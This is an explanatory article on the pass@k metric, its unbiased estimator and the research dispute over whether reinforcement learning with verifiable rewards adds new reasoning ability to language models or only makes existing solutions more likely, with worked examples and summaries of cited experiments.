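# The pass@k metric and the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to language models

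## What pass@k measures and how it is estimated

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers sampled from a language model is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Researchers first used it to score computer programs written by models. It later became the main evidence in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning ability or only makes it solve more reliably the problems it could already solve. If the gain is only in reliability, the model before training should catch up when given enough tries. If training adds ability, there should be some problems that the earlier model still can't solve in any realistic number of tries. Yue and colleagues framed the question this way in 2025 by comparing pass@k before and after training. Most experiments on this question use open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

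The base model is the model before reinforcement learning. Usually it has only been pretrained to predict text, though in some experiments it has also been trained on worked solutions. A verifier is a program that marks an answer right or wrong; the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics among the typical cases. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a model to make answers that a verifier accepts more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on the training of a family of open models. Earlier practice relied on a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer, and RLVR replaces it with a verifier. The model generates several answers to each problem, called rollouts, the verifier marks them, and an update shifts the model's probabilities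 towards the accepted ones. In the *Tulu 3* version, training maximises the verifier's mark minus a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a fixed reference model. In this plain form of RLVR, the model is never trained on a correct solution that it did not generate itself, which is a reason to doubt that it learns anything new.

### From ranked search to random samples

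Early work on program generation often scored a program by its resemblance to a reference solution. Because programs that look alike can behave differently, *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) ran them against test cases instead. The task was to translate line-by-line pseudocode into C++. A translation model proposed 100 candidates for each line, and a search combined these into whole programs, starting with the most probable combination. Each trial compiled and tested one program. The "success rate at B" was the share of test examples for which the search produced an accepted program within B trials. With 100 trials, the best method reached 44.7%, against about 25% for the single most probable translation.

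These trials were successive entries on a ranked list, not random samples, and the search reordered or pruned the list when the compiler reported errors. In one of the two test sets, 44.8% of the programs contained a line for which none of the 100 candidates was correct, so even an unlimited search could have solved at most 55.2%.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit Kulal and colleagues with pass@k, but they turned it into a statistic of random samples. Their paper introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub. Suppose that one sampled answer to a given problem is correct with success probability p. Then k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and for that problem

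pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The score on a whole test is the average of this quantity over the problems. Chen and colleagues print three problems on which the success probability of Codex is 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives these values for them:

| Success probability p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
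| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

By k = 100, only the hardest problem can still raise the average much. The table also shows why one cannot compute a test's pass@k from its average accuracy. Putting the average, p = 0.358, into the formula gives a pass@10 of 0.988, far above the correct 0.631.

### The estimator and its proof

In practice nobody knows p. The direct method is to draw k samples for each problem, record whether any of them passed, and average over the problems. This is right on average but noisy, because each problem yields a single yes or no. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of samples, counted the c correct ones, and computed

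1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a.

Any k of the n samples, chosen without regard to whether they are correct, are a fair draw of k samples from the model. There are C(n, k) such subsets, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only wrong answers, so the formula gives the share of subsets with at least one correct answer. Each subset gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k, meaning one that is neither too high nor too low on average. The average of these estimates is also unbiased, even though the subsets overlap. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove the result this way in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*.

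The original proof by Chen and colleagues starts from the fact that c follows a binomial distribution. The expected value of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is a sum over the possible counts i, with terms

[C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i).

The three binomial coefficients reduce to C(n − k, i). Factoring (1 − p)^k out of the sum leaves terms that add up to 1 by the binomial theorem, so the expected share of all-wrong subsets is exactly (1 − p)^k.

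Estimating p by c/n and computing 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives a result that is too low on average when k > 1. Take n = 10 samples, c = 3 correct, and k = 5. Of the 252 subsets of five, 21 contain no correct answer, so the unbiased estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. Using c/n for p gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832. This example alone doesn't prove that the second method is biased, since 0.832 would be the true value if p were exactly 0.3. The bias appears when we average over the values of c that chance could have produced. The function 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave, meaning its curve flattens as p grows, so an underestimate of p lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it.

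For example, let p = 0.5 and n = k = 2, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. The count c is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. For these counts, the unbiased estimator returns 0, 1 and 1, which average to 0.75 when weighted by these probabilities. The shortcut returns 0, 0.75 and 1, which average to 0.625.

Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm the bias. It distorts comparisons between models, since one can seem better merely because someone drew more samples from it.

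Computing the unbiased formula directly runs into enormous numbers: C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58. Cancelling the common factors leaves a product of c ordinary fractions,

pass@k ≈ 1 − ∏ (1 − k/i), with i running from n − c + 1 to n.

In the example above, i takes the values 8, 9 and 10, and the product is 3/8 × 4/9 × 1/2 = 1/12, so the estimate is again 1 − 1/12 ≈ 0.917. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every subset of size k contains a correct one, so the estimate is 1.

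Walder and Karkhanis show that pass@k has no unbiased estimator when n is smaller than k. The expected value of anything computed from n right-or-wrong marks is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whereas pass@k is a polynomial in p of degree k. An unbiased estimate of pass@1000 therefore requires at least 1,000 samples per problem.

### The Codex results and the choice of temperature

Chen and colleagues applied the estimator to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of the training data, already contained solutions to many published problems. With n = 200 samples per problem, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% at k = 1 and 70.2% at k = 100, though their results table gives 72.3% at k = 100. Klu's *HumanEval benchmark*, a software vendor's glossary page, describes the test as saturated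 and superseded for comparing frontier models as of October 2026.

The best sampling temperature can depend on k. Temperature controls how far sampling strays from the model's most probable continuations. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Staying close to the likeliest answer helps when there is only one try, but over a hundred tries it produces near-copies, and more varied answers raise the chance that at least one works. A pass@k curve therefore describes a model together with its sampling settings, and two models may need different settings to get their best results.

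The same paper has an early example of this in Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. For every k above 1, Codex-S did best at slightly higher temperatures than Codex, which Chen and colleagues suggest is because it had learned a narrower distribution of answers. Across model sizes, it beat Codex by an average of 6.5 percentage points at pass@1 and 15.1 points at pass@100. The extra training was supervised, on existing solutions, so the result is not evidence about RLVR, but it shows that further training can raise pass@k at large k more than it raises pass@1.

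### What the number leaves out

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, even if no one could tell which one. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score obtained when an oracle that knows the unit tests in advance picks the best sample. In their experiments, Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem. Drawing 100 samples and keeping the one with the highest mean log-probability, roughly the one in which the model was most confident word by word, raised this to 44.5%. Having the oracle choose among the samples raised it to 77.5%. Most of the apparent gain from repeated sampling therefore depended on having the tests.

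Pass@k also doesn't measure reliability. At a large enough k, a model that solves a task once in twenty attempts scores almost the same as one that solves it every time. For customer service and similar work, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed rather than at least one. For one task it equals p^k, and its unbiased estimator is C(c, k) / C(n, k). On the paper's simulated retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had a success probability of 0.61, pass^8 would be about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

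Pass@k and pass^k still differ widely in recent models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 simulated business tasks 20 times each. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once (pass@20) and succeeded in 51.70% of attempts (pass@1), but it solved only 10.93% of the tasks all 20 times (pass^20). Its pass@20 would therefore be of little help to someone choosing a model for such work. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%, which put it about 15 points ahead of Qwen on the first measure and about 37 points ahead on the second.

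The oracle is less of a problem in the dispute over RLVR, which is about whether the model can produce a correct answer. An oracle is a reasonable way to check that. The trained model's pass@1 separately measures how useful it is with one try.

### Coverage and the move to mathematics

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) extended the metric beyond code and to much larger values of k. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample. For programming tasks, coverage is the same as pass@k. For the mathematics datasets GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder problems), they checked each sample's final answer against the known solution instead of running unit tests.

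Coverage rose steadily as the number of samples grew by several orders of magnitude. On 128 problems from MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried choosing one answer without the oracle, using majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer, and reward models. Over the same range, the best improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because the additional correct answers were too rare for either method to select.

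The scores of very small models also rose with more samples. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000. The second figure is hard to take as a measure of mathematical skill, because only the final answer is checked and thousands of tries leave ample room for lucky guesses. Writing a program that passes its tests is harder to do by accident, and every Pythia model scored zero on the programming set CodeContests even with 10,000 samples.

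Brown and colleagues also point out that any model that gives every sequence of text a non-zero probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Coverage would then be the same for all such models, so a claim that a model can or cannot solve a problem is meaningful only for a stated number of samples.

### Estimating the curve from few samples

Generating thousands of samples per problem takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to predict pass@k at large k from fewer samples. A common method has been to fit a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k and extend it to larger k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) list three faults of this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*: the fitted points come from the same samples and so are not independent, they differ in precision, and the pattern at small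 k may not hold at large k.

Their alternative models how the probability of success, p, varies across problems, rather than modeling the curve directly. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that best fit the observed counts of right and wrong answers, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. This average has the closed form 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. Because the curve at large k depends mainly on problems with p near zero, they also use most of their samples on the hardest problems. In every setting they tested, their predictions matched reference values from 10,000 samples per problem at least as well as the older methods' predictions did.

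Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, extend the idea by fitting a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, and obtain pass^k and confidence intervals from the same fit. They used five trials per task to predict results at k = 60, and compared the predictions with estimates from 80 trials. Their error measure combines pass^60 with the average of pass@1 to pass@60. On 3,600 graduate-level science questions, the average error was 1.42 percentage points, against 13.65 for the biased shortcut. On two collections of competition mathematics, with 30 to 53 problems per test, the errors were 4.84 and 6.55 points. For AIME 2025, a contest set of only 30 problems, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. They still recommend the direct estimator once the number of trials reaches k.

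In *Don't Pass@k* (2025), Hariri, Samandar and colleagues propose dropping the metric when samples are few, because the rankings it produces are unstable. They instead estimate each model's underlying success probability with an interval around it, and declare a difference between models only when their intervals do not overlap. This is sound advice for ranking models by accuracy, but it does not help with the rare successes that are central to the argument about RLVR.

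The fitted curves are also least reliable for those rare successes. A Beta distribution gives no weight to a success probability of exactly zero, so every fitted curve must climb to 100% as k grows, even if the model can never solve some of the problems. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues consider a separate allowance for problems the model never solves, and found it particularly informative in a setting where many success probabilities were close to zero. One of the central questions in the dispute is whether a base model's chance of solving a hard problem is tiny or zero, and an extrapolation that assumes the chance is above zero can't answer it. Drawing all the samples instead of extrapolating reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. After 10,000 failures in a row, p could still be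 as high as 0.0003, since a run of failures that long would then occur about one time in twenty.

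## The case that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely

The main evidence for this view is a pair of pass@k curves that cross. For example, a base model might have a success probability of 0.02 on each of ten test problems, and RLVR might raise this to 0.6 on six of them and lower it to 0 on the other four.

| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 36.0% |
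| 10 | 18.3% | 60.0% |
| 46 | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 60.0% |

The trained model is far better with one try, but it can never score above 60%, and the base model overtakes it at k = 46, the crossover. This kind of training is sharpening, which makes correct answers that the base model already produces more likely without adding new ones. Expansion, by contrast, lets the model solve problems that the base model could not solve within a stated number of samples.

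A crossover shows only a net loss in the number of problems solved. If the test included two more problems, each with a success probability of 0 for the base model and 0.6 for the trained model, the curves would still cross, even though training had made two new problems solvable. The case for pure sharpening therefore also needs evidence about which problems each model solves.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) had already described the pattern. It introduced GRPO, a training algorithm that generates a group of rollouts for each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On GSM8K and MATH, reinforcement learning improved a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy under majority voting but not its pass@k. The researchers concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its "fundamental capabilities". They tested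 only one instruction-tuned model, and its rewards came from a reward model instead of directly from a verifier. They also suspected that their narrow choice of training questions and simple sampling method had limited the result.

### The experiments of Yue and colleagues

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues published a much broader comparison, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The paper was later a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

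The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied GRPO directly to pretrained models and rewarded only correct answers. The tests also included two models with strong results on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. The programming and visual tests started from models that already had some fine-tuning.

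They sampled the base and trained models at temperature 0.6, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer on most tasks, and gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt. They drew 128 samples per problem on most mathematics sets and 1,024 on the small competition sets. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The curves for the programming and visual tests were similar.

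The lists of solved problems are more direct evidence. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of problems from the programming test LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which (number 430) the base model had also solved.

Correct final answers can also come from faulty reasoning. CoT-Pass@K, a stricter variant of the metric, tries to exclude these cases. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the correct one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the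 trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, after they removed problems that seemed easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, with one ambiguous base-model case left out. The GSM8K result is good evidence that rare successes can be genuine. The AIME24 counts are too small to support much of a conclusion about harder problems, but guessing is less of a concern in the programming results.

Yue and colleagues next examined whether the base model could plausibly have generated the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. For two AIME24 problems, they generated 16 answers with each model and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. Its perplexity on the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for its own answers, so the trained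 model's text looked typical of the base model.

They also considered whether the trained model fell behind only because its answers were less varied. When they raised its temperature until its output was about as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it.

Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, had a pass@k well above its base model's at every k tested. As with Codex-S, training on solutions from outside the model's own samples raised coverage, so a base model does not always have the higher pass@k at large k.

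### Six algorithms and a longer run

To test whether the choice of algorithm mattered, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms: PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. They trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and held out another 821 for testing. Each training problem got eight rollouts per update.

After training with six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@1 on the held-out problems rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. Pass@256 was 69.1% for the base model and between 67.0% and 69.7% for the trained models. Yue and colleagues call the difference between the base model's pass@256 and a trained model's pass@1 the sampling efficiency gap. It stayed above 40 points for every algorithm, so even if the training only made existing solutions more likely, it left many of them unreliable in a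 single attempt.

GRPO's behaviour over a longer run is stronger evidence of a loss:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The 5.2-point fall in pass@256 is a net loss of about 43 problems. Most of the fall came after step 150, when accuracy was still rising fast on the training problems but only slowly on the held-out ones, so overtraining may explain part of it. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight slightly improved pass@k at large k, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

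GRPO's formula may explain why rare solutions are hard to learn. If every rollout in a group fails, each one's reward equals the group average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. When each rollout has a 0.02 probability of success, about 85% of groups of eight fail entirely. Yue and colleagues argue on the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training might find a solution with a chance of one in 10,000 or 100,000 given millions of samples, but is very unlikely to find one with a chance of one in ten billion.

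On the same page, Yue and colleagues say they do not claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base. In their conference slides, they say that current RLVR gains "rarely expand" the reasoning boundary, and limit their conclusion to methods in the open-source community. They also report that a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a stronger model trained purely with RLVR, showed the same pattern.

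### Objections to the measurements

Some results for individual algorithms contradict the claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark within the range tested. At k = 256, the model trained with Reinforce++ scored higher than the base model on all three sets: 67.7% against 67.2% on the training problems, 69.7% against 69.1% on the held-out ones, and 96.8% against 96.2% on MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. On MATH500, the models trained with the other five algorithms also scored higher than the base model. These margins are small, and the curves might cross at a larger k.

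The curves are also noisy at their right-hand ends. Yue and colleagues set the number of samples equal to the largest k they plotted, so each problem's estimate there depends only on whether at least one sample solved it. Each AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and two identical models with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem per sample would disagree about 46% of the time on whether 1,024 samples solve it. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Tu, Wu and colleagues also warn that single runs on small benchmarks are unstable. They still find that several reported RLVR gains shrink when both models get the same sampling budget, which fits the sharpening view.

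Whether training appears to expand what a model can solve depends on how many times the base model is sampled, as an example on the project page shows. Another group had reported that its trained model solved four AIME24 problems that the base model failed to solve in 64 samples. Yue and colleagues sampled the base model further and found correct solutions to three of them within 1,024 samples and to the fourth after 5,120. By their standard, the base model could already solve all four problems, even though training had expanded what the model could solve within 64 samples.

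The perplexity test is weaker than it looks. It covered only two problems, and because perplexity is an average per token, a few very unlikely steps may barely affect it in a long, predictable text. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 have a probability of 0.99 and ten decisive ones have a probability of 0.01. Its perplexity is only about 1.06, yet the base model would choose all ten decisive tokens about once in 10^20 attempts. Wordiness and repetition of the question also lower perplexity without making the key idea more likely.

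In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) retested the four SimpleRL-Zoo models on 1,000 problems with 128 samples each. Yang estimated the uncertainty of the whole difference between two curves at once, and accepted a crossover only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one. All four pairs of curves crossed visibly, at values of k from 25 to 74. Only the 7-billion-parameter model passed the test, and it did so narrowly and failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. The crossovers may still be real, because the test often misses small effects. For another model with a shallow crossover, Yang estimates that 1,000 problems with 256 samples each would reveal the trained model's disadvantage at large k only about one time in five.

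The limit on answer length can also change the result, since an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers and 12.2% of the trained model's, and the curves did not cross. At 32,000 tokens, they crossed and passed the test, so the shorter limit had understated the base model's coverage. The limit was not a major factor for the four SimpleRL-Zoo models, whose base versions rarely ran out of tokens.

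Some crossovers remain under better measurement. On 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit, Yang confirmed them for DeepScaleR-1.5B and for ProRL-1.5B, which was trained for much longer. Each scored about two points below its base model at k = 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no supported loss. Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four variants of GRPO and measured them up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the base model near k = 200 and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems at k = 4,096, though only one of the crossovers passed the full test. A version that learned from reference solutions solved 24 more problems than the base model, which agrees with the distillation result.

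DeepScaleR-1.5B never solved 33 of the 1,060 problems that its base model had solved at least once, and it mostly repeated one wrong answer to each. Its net loss was about 21 problems, so it must also have solved about 12 that the base model had missed in 128 samples. Some of those 12 solutions may be luck, but the crossover does not rule out gains on some problems.

### Why a gain at one try can cost coverage

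Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a mathematical explanation. Liu assumes that a model chooses from a fixed list of solution strategies shared across all problems. It picks strategy j with weight w_j, and the weights add up to 1. If strategy j solves problem x with probability q_xj, the success probability on that problem is

p_x = Σ w_j q_xj.

Let f_j be the average success of strategy j over all problems. Training leaves the strategies themselves unchanged and adjusts only their weights:

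new w_j = w_j e^(τ f_j) / Σ_i w_i e^(τ f_i),

where τ measures the amount of training. This is the tilt formula. It multiplies the weight of each strategy by a factor that grows with its average success, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. The formula is exact for an idealised training algorithm, and GRPO follows it approximately in Liu's simulations.

Suppose strategy A always solves six problems out of ten and strategy B always solves the other four. Neither works on the other's problems. The base model gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4, so its pass@1 is 52% and its pass@2 is 76%. With τ = 10, the weights become about 0.917 and 0.083. Pass@1 rises to 58.3%, but pass@2 falls to 65.9%, because the model now rarely tries B, the only strategy that solves the other four problems.

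Liu's no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. If each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any change that raises pass@1 must lower the success probability on at least one problem. This is because at least one strategy must lose weight, which makes the model less likely to solve the problems that only that strategy can solve. The result also holds if other strategies have a small enough chance of solving those problems. The theorem assumes that the model uses the same strategy weights for every problem. If it could adjust them separately for each problem, idealised training would never reduce any success probability.

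A loss on one problem is not enough to make the curves cross. Liu also assumes that the problems the base model finds hardest can be solved only by strategies whose success rate is below the base model's pass@1. The tilt formula then reduces the weight of all those strategies, so the lowest success probability in the test falls. At large k, the problem with the lowest success probability accounts for most of the remaining failures, so the base model must eventually have the higher pass@k.

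Yang and Liu also independently prove a limit on how often the pass@k curves can cross. Training changes the share of problems with a success probability at or below p, by an amount that depends on p. The curves cannot cross more times than this amount changes sign as p increases. Yang shows that they cross at most once if a single break-even difficulty separates the problems that gain from those that lose. Preserving the order of difficulty is not enough to guarantee this, although Liu claims it is. For example, training could raise the success probability from 0.9 to 0.95 on 80% of problems, lower it from 0.5 to 0.3 on 10%, and raise it from 0.01 to 0.02 on the other 10%. The order is unchanged, but the trained model leads at k = 1, trails at k = 5 and leads again at k = 50.

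Real training also does not appear to have a single break-even difficulty. Yang found two AIME problems that the base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After the ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

### The limits of the theorem

Liu gives cases in which moving weight to one strategy does no harm. This happens if the strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem, and it can happen if the strategy is nearly as good as the specialists on their own problems and much better elsewhere. Even when performance on some problem falls, a crossover may not follow if a generally successful strategy also covers the hardest problems. The paper's main text reports no crossovers in 400 simulations of this situation, but its appendix gives a rate of 15%, so crossovers may occur even when the condition that forces one is not met.

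The theorem also assumes that every strategy solves at least one problem, but base models waste many attempts. If the base model in the opening example gives 0.02 of its weight to A, 0.02 to B and 0.96 to a useless strategy, its success probability is 0.02 on all ten problems. With τ = 10, A's weight grows to about 0.80 and B's to about 0.11, so the success probability rises on every problem. A begins to crowd out B only with more training, and B's weight is back below 0.02 at τ = 20. Yang's results include a plausible real case. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers within the token limit, and its SimpleRL-Zoo version stayed ahead of it at every k up to 128.

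Liu trained no language models and checked the theory against one published set of curves for Qwen2.5-7B. On Omni-MATH, GRPO led by 14.9 points at k = 1 but trailed by 0.8 at k = 256. Both figures exactly match the differences in Yue and colleagues' results, so they may not be independent evidence.

The assumption of a fixed list of strategies matters most for the wider dispute. Under the tilt formula, a strategy that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight however long training lasts, so the mathematical model excludes new strategies by assumption. It also holds every q_xj constant, which means training cannot improve how well a language model carries out a strategy it already has. If training reduced arithmetic mistakes, for example, many strategies could succeed more often at once, and pass@k could rise at every k without a loss on any problem.

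## The case that reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

The crossovers Yue and colleagues found in mathematics may partly reflect lucky answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k at large k credits base models with solving problems that they answer correctly only through faulty reasoning. Other researchers who think RLVR adds ability have turned to tasks where they can determine more precisely what the base model could do before training.

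### Counting only sound solutions

One example is an AIME 2024 problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. It asks for the greatest number that is less than the square of the diagonal BD for every such rhombus. The base model Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would give BD² = 960. It also misplaced a point, and the two mistakes together produced the correct answer, 480.

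CoT-Pass@K counts a sample as a success only if both its final answer and its chain of thought are correct. It uses the same estimator as pass@k, except that c counts only the samples that meet both conditions.

Reading so many solutions by hand is impractical, so Wen and colleagues use a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. They prompt it to check each chain of thought for missing steps and for errors of calculation, logic and concept, and then to answer yes or no. The judge gives three separate verdicts on each chain. They report results under three rules, which accept a chain if at least one, most, or all of its verdicts are yes.

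The lenient rule reduces the risk of rejecting sound chains, while the strict rule reduces the risk of accepting faulty ones. If the judge wrongly rejected 30% of sound chains on each reading and its errors were independent, the strict rule would reject 66% of sound chains and the lenient rule only 3%. But a model that reads the same text three times will probably repeat some of its mistakes, so each rule would prevent fewer errors than it would if the mistakes were independent.

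Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from it on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with and even overtook the trained model, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

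RLVR made less difference on the other three tests. On MATH500 and AMC23, a set from an easier contest, the base and RLVR models differed little at large k, because the base model could solve most of the problems properly with enough attempts. On Minerva, RLVR brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training problems were all mathematical and had whole-number answers.

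The AIME result seems to conflict with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, which mostly favoured the base model. This is partly because those checks left out the AIME24 problems that looked easy to guess, where CoT-Pass@K should lower the base model's score most. Wen and colleagues cover all 60 problems from the two contests but rely on a small model to judge the solutions. Its prompt treats missing steps as errors, so the judge may reject a terse solution that a human marker would accept. That would lower the score of whichever model writes more tersely.

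Wen and colleagues manually checked cases where pass@k was slightly above zero but CoT-Pass@K was zero, and they agreed with the judge's objections. Guessing therefore very likely inflates the base model's AIME scores at large k. It is uncertain how much of the gap would remain with a better judge.

A further experiment by Wen and colleagues depends less on the judge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on chains of thought that models had written at different stages of RLVR, all for the same training problems. Training on chains from the final stage brought the base model's pass@1 on AIME close to that of DAPO-Qwen-32B. Even chains that the judge had marked as faulty became better training material as RLVR went on, so the written reasoning had improved in ways that the yes-or-no verdicts didn't capture. The experiment doesn't rule out that the base model could already write such chains, but only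 rarely, and that RLVR made them common.

### Programming, where guessing is harder

Wen and colleagues also tested models on programming problems to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. They compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model it was trained from using RLVR, on six versions of LiveCodeBench. The trained model had the higher pass@k on most versions, for k up to 1,024. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same starting model, also stayed ahead of it on the one version they tested. At large k, Skywork's lead came only from the medium and hard problems.

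This is stronger evidence than the AIME result because it doesn't depend on a judge, and because the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. But it doesn't hold for every pair of models. In the programming comparison by Yue and colleagues, the base model solved more problems than the trained one.

It doesn't carry over to mathematics either. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B had no clear advantage over the same distilled model at large k on either AIME set, even when measured by CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned from distillation most of what it could learn about mathematics from answer-based rewards.

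### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why rewarding only final answers should favour sound reasoning. Let α be the probability that a correct chain of thought leads to a correct answer, and β the same probability for an incorrect chain. Their key assumption, the "Logic Prior", is that α is greater than β. If the model writes a correct chain with probability p_c, its average reward on the problem is

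μ = p_c α + (1 − p_c) β.

GRPO weights each rollout by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. For a large group, the expected advantages are

- (1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ for a correct chain, and
- −p_c (α − β) / σ for an incorrect chain.

Whenever α exceeds β, the expected advantage is positive for correct chains and negative for incorrect ones, so on average the update makes correct chains more likely. For example, if p_c = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the average reward is 0.135, and the expected advantages are about 2.24 for correct chains and −0.25 for incorrect ones.

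In this example, a third of the rewarded rollouts still contain faulty reasoning, and each gets the same reward as a sound one. Wen and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they repeated the DAPO training. After 400 steps, the model answered many training problems correctly almost every time, but on the median such problem, the judge accepted only about 70% of the chains of thought behind those correct answers. Once every rollout in a group has the correct answer, all the advantages are zero, so the answer-based reward cannot remove the remaining reasoning errors.

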